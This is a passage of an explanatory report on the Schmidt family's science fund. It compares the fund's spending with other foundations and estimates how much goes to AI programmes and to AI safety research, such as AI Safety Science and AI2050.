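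There are reasons to doubt that the Fund works as a lobbying arm, though. The law bars a private foundation from using its assets for its donors' private benefit, and the Fund answered "No" on its 2021 return when asked whether it had tried to influence legislation. That answer does not rule out less direct influence, such as through policy research, which is generally legal to publish. Many of the grants also go to universities for subjects such as sea ice and telescopes, which have little to do with Anthropic's value.

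Schmidt's financial interests can also conflict with one another. Research that exposes dangerous behaviour in AI models could hurt a company he owns, or it could help Anthropic if customers saw it as safer than its rivals. He has also invested in Mistral AI, which competes with Anthropic. This makes it hard to predict which grants would make him richer, but a grantee who studies any of these companies still has good reason to disclose who paid for the work.

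## How does the spending compare with other science funders, and how much goes to AI?

The Fund spends about as much in a year as some American foundations with roughly five times its assets. The Fund's announced AI programmes cost the equivalent of about 15% to 23% of its 2024 disbursements. The share for AI safety is smaller and harder to estimate. It could be anywhere from 1% to 11%, depending mostly on what counts as safety.

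### The Fund spends like a much larger foundation

The Fund is smaller than the largest science funders, such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Wellcome and the Gates Foundation, which each hold tens of billions of dollars. They are also hard to compare with it because the Howard Hughes institute employs many of the scientists it supports, Wellcome is a British charity that files no Form 990-PF, and the Gates Foundation works mostly on global health and development.

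The David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation, both Californian, are closer comparisons because they spend about as much as the Fund. The Packard Foundation's money came from the computer company Hewlett-Packard. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation is one of several bodies through which Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan give. All the totals below include spending outside science.

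| Funder and year | Yearly spending (US$ million) | What the figure counts | Assets at year end (US$ billion) | Spending as a share of assets |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| The Fund, 2024 | 315.9 | Charitable disbursements | 1.6 | 19.9% |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation, 2024 | 388.7 | Charitable disbursements | 7.5 | 5.2% |
| Packard Foundation, 2025 | 322 | Grants awarded | 8.8 | 3.7% |

The Packard figures come from the foundation's *2025 Impact Report*. An award is a promise to pay, so the closest figure for the Fund is the $228.7 million of grants it recorded in 2024, or 14% of its assets. Packard's 3.7% excludes staff and other charitable costs, as well as $33.5 million of new loans and share purchases for charitable purposes. Including those loans and purchases would raise it only to about 4%.

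Packard would have to give away almost $1.3 billion a year to award 14% of its assets. Investment returns of around 4% would cover its current giving, while the Fund would need returns of about 20% to cover its own.

Packard probably spends less on science than the Fund does. It put $88 million into a category that combines climate, oceans and scientific discovery. Another $85 million went to long-standing commitments, which include a children's hospital and an aquarium as well as an ocean research institute and science fellowships. Even if all $173 million had paid for research, that would be slightly less than $179 million, the low estimate for the Fund's science grants in 2024.

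The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation is more like the Fund, since its donors are still adding money. It received $690.5 million in gifts in 2024, far more than it disbursed, according to its Form 990-PF. Those gifts and investment gains increased its assets from $6.3 billion to $7.5 billion. At the Chan Zuckerberg foundation's payout ratio, the Fund would have disbursed only about $82 million.

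The Chan Zuckerberg foundation also does more of its work itself than the Fund does. Staff and other operating costs made up 39% of its disbursements, compared with 23% at the Fund. The foundation's tax return understates the couple's support for science because it leaves out anything they give through their other organisations.

Packard's median grant in 2025 was $240,000, while Granted AI puts the Fund's median at $50,000 across 1,079 grants. But many of the Fund's grants are small stipends for teenagers in Rise and for Schmidt Science Fellows, and university research grants are usually much bigger.

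### What the AI programmes cost

The table below lists the amounts Schmidt Sciences has announced for AI and its calls for proposals in 2026. It groups them by main purpose: making AI safer, studying or shaping its effects on society, or using it as a research tool.

| Purpose | Programme | Announced total (US$ million) | Length | Estimated cost per year (US$ million) |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| AI safety | AI Safety Science, 2025 | 10 | Not stated | 3.3–10.0 |
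| AI safety | Science of Trustworthy AI, 2026 | Not stated | 1–3 years | Unknown |
| AI safety | Interpretability pilot, 2026 | Not stated | 1–3 years | Unknown |
| AI safety | Multi-agent safety fund, 2026 | Part of 10 | 1–2 years | Unknown |
| AI safety | Alignment Project, from 2025 | Part of about 36 | Not stated | Unknown |
| AI and society | AI2050, from 2022 | 125 | 5 years | 17.3–25.0 |
| AI and society | AI at Work, 2026 | Over 3 | Not stated | 1.0 |
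| AI as a research tool | AI in Science postdoctoral fellowships | 148 | Not stated | 18.5–29.6 |
| AI as a research tool | Humanities awards, 2025 and 2026 | 21 | Not stated | 7.0 |
| | **Total where an estimate is possible** | | | **47–73** |

The original 2022 promise of $125 million over five years for AI2050 works out at $25 million a year. The fellowships themselves seem to cost less, about $17.3 million a year with three cohorts running at once, as they were in late 2026. Schmidt Sciences (2024) promised 25 fellows up to $12 million over two years. The 2025 cohort of 28 received more than $18 million over three years, according to Harvard's engineering school (Harvard SEAS, 2025). For 2026, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) reports up to $16 million over three years for another 28.

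Those fellowships do not seem to add up to $125 million. The three cohorts come to $46 million for 81 people, or about $570,000 each. Harvard SEAS counted 99 fellows after the fourth cohort, which leaves 46 in the first two. Those 46 would have needed about $1.7 million each, three times the later average, to use up the rest of the pledge. Some of the difference could be extra money for computing and collaborations, which Kohlhaas says fellows may also receive. The lower yearly figure is probably closer to what the programme costs now.

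The largest AI programme is for postdoctoral researchers, scientists who have recently finished a doctorate. UC San Diego, one of the first nine universities to take part, described it as a $148 million initiative for about 160 fellows a year. The fellows apply AI to the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. Over five years, the money would come to $185,000 a year for each place, which is a lot for a postdoc even with benefits and travel. Over eight years, it would be about $116,000. The table uses both.

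UC San Diego also mentioned that Schmidt Futures' efforts to support AI talent totalled $400 million. AI2050 and the postdoctoral fellowships together come to $273 million. If both are part of that total, the other $127 million went, or was due to go, to other programmes.

The remaining awards are smaller. In December 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced $11 million to bring AI into humanities research, and in January 2026 it gave over $3 million to study how AI affects jobs. In October 2026 it announced a further $10 million for a single large AI and humanities programme. The table uses an assumed length of three years for each of these awards, the same as recent AI2050 fellowships.

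### What share of the Fund's spending is that?

The AI total of $47 million to $73 million a year equals 15% to 23% of the Fund's 2024 disbursements. It is more than the $37.3 million a year for the six commitments outside AI, although the AI list goes back to 2022 and the non-AI list starts in 2024.

These programmes do not all fall in the same year, so the percentage is only a measure of size. It also leaves out the 2026 safety calls and some direct grants. Counting the $10.4 million grant to Kyutai, for example, would raise the range to about 18% to 26%. If new telescopes pushed the Fund's yearly spending to $430 million, the programmes in the table would make up only 11% to 17% of that spending.

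Biohub, the Chan Zuckerberg research organisation, has promised $500 million to a single AI-related project, more than all the Schmidt totals in the table combined. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) describes the project, which aims to produce open biological data for training AI models. Of Biohub's $500 million, $400 million is for new measurement technology and $100 million is for research elsewhere.

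The project's headline total of $1.8 billion seems to include more than $500 million that the American government had already spent on existing datasets. That leaves about $1.3 billion of new support, some of it in computing and equipment.

Other science funders are making much smaller moves into AI. Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians cope with AI's rapid rise in their field. That is about as much as one year's group of AI2050 fellows receives.

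### What the safety money pays for

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems reliable, under human control and hard to misuse. Schmidt Sciences' first programme for it, AI Safety Science, gave $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each, to develop ways of testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) names Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter and Arvind Narayanan among the recipients. Bengio is a pioneer of modern AI, Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Narayanan co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

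The 2026 programme, Science of Trustworthy AI, allows much larger grants. Schmidt Sciences offered one- to three-year grants in two tiers, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million or more, and said it was most interested in the larger proposals. It wants research on why safety-trained models still pick up goals that fail under pressure or in unfamiliar situations, and on how to supervise systems whose work people can no longer check directly.

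Ten large grants of $3 million each, spread over three years, would cost $10 million a year, as much as the whole 2025 programme.

A separate pilot covers interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods that detect and reduce deception by models. The methods must do better than those that study only a model's answers, without access to its inner workings. Schmidt Sciences said good progress might lead to "a significantly larger investment", but gave no amount.

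The other two safety efforts pool money from several funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* pays for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents run by different people or companies interact. Schmidt Sciences manages the call for proposals. The partners include Google DeepMind and a British government research agency, and Google's charitable arm supports the fund. The Alignment Project, led by the British government's AI Security Institute, funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. Neither announcement gives Schmidt Sciences' share.

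Besides cash, the 2026 calls offer researchers computing time, help from software engineers and credits for commercial AI models. If the Fund pays for these centrally, the grant amounts will not include them.

### Why the AI safety share could be 1% or 11%

Some AI2050 fellows work on AI safety, and others use AI to advance science. In the 2026 cohort, Francis Bach is designing an outside check on whether an AI system's actions are justified, and Sahar Abdelnabi is working on safe cooperation between AI agents, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Bernhard Schölkopf is building models that learn cause and effect and could support scientific discovery.

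Kohlhaas describes a similar mix among the three fellows at Carnegie Mellon University. Andrea Bajcsy's work on steering robots safely clearly counts, while Akari Asai's work on AI agents for scientific research mostly does not. Daniel Fried's work on how teams of AI agents can verify one another's commitments could be classified either way.

| What counts as AI safety | Cost per year (US$ million) | Share of the Fund's 2024 disbursements |
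|---|---:|---:|
| AI Safety Science, spread over three years | 3.3 | 1.1% |
| AI Safety Science, all in one year | 10.0 | 3.2% |
| AI Safety Science and half of AI2050 | 12.0–22.5 | 3.8%–7.1% |
| AI Safety Science and all of AI2050 | 20.7–35.0 | 6.5%–11.1% |

Counting all of AI2050 overstates the share, given what its fellows study. Counting half is a guess based on a handful of projects, but it seems more reasonable than counting all or none of it. The 2025 safety programme's share alone is at most about 3%, since that figure assumes Schmidt Sciences paid the whole $10 million in one year. The 2026 grants could push the share well above that.

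### How that compares with AI safety funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the main private funders of AI safety. It supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That grant is more than three times what AI Safety Science gave to 27 projects. The grant may cover several years, but Coefficient Giving has many other safety grantees, so its yearly safety spending is probably well above Schmidt Sciences'.

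The gap could widen. Stan links a further $40 billion a year to two stock-market listings by AI companies, which is more than 120 times what the Fund disbursed in 2024 and far more than AI safety research could plausibly use soon. The figure is better read as a sign of how much AI wealth might become available for giving than as a forecast of safety grants.

The closest comparison among public funders is the Alignment Project. When the project started in July 2025, Schmidt Sciences (2025) said the coalition planned to direct up to $20 million to research, with grants of up to $1.3 million each. UK AISI, the British institute that leads the project, later announced the first 60 grants and raised total support to £27 million, or roughly $36 million.

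Some of that money is private. The backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, according to the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If each backer also counts its contribution in its own total, adding up the funders' announcements will count some of the money twice.

Still, $36 million spread over three years would be $12 million a year, compared with $3.3 million a year for AI Safety Science if its money is spread the same way. Schmidt Sciences looks like a medium-sized funder of AI safety, though its 2026 awards, which it has not yet published, could change that.

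### What Schmidt Sciences staff say about private AI money

Michael Belinsky, who leads the AI Safety Science programme, said in 2025 that the field was "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government". The small share of the Fund's own money that goes to safety fits his description, although a funder that has just entered a field has a reason to say this, because it hopes others will join.

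His colleague Suhas Mahesh is more concerned about AI for science. In *Braver, Newer Science*, slides for a talk at the National Academies, Mahesh (2025) asks whether academic AI research risks becoming irrelevant and how philanthropy should respond to "enormous private capital". He warns several times of "private capture", which seems to mean a few companies controlling the tools scientists need.

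One answer in the slides is to pay for shared data. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, allowed Google DeepMind to build AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Mahesh asks which other fields could have an archive like it. He also wants better evidence on whether AI makes scientists more productive, whether it narrows the range of their ideas, and where the new tools fail.

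Schmidt Sciences does work with AI companies, though. OpenAI gave Schmidt Sciences' safety grantees access to its models, and Google DeepMind is a partner in the multi-agent fund. This helps academics study systems they could not afford to build, but it also makes them dependent on companies whose products they may need to criticise.

Companies can also pay for open data themselves. Google DeepMind, its sister company Isomorphic Labs and Meta are putting a combined $300 million into Biohub's open biology project, nearly as much as the Fund paid out for all purposes in 2024.
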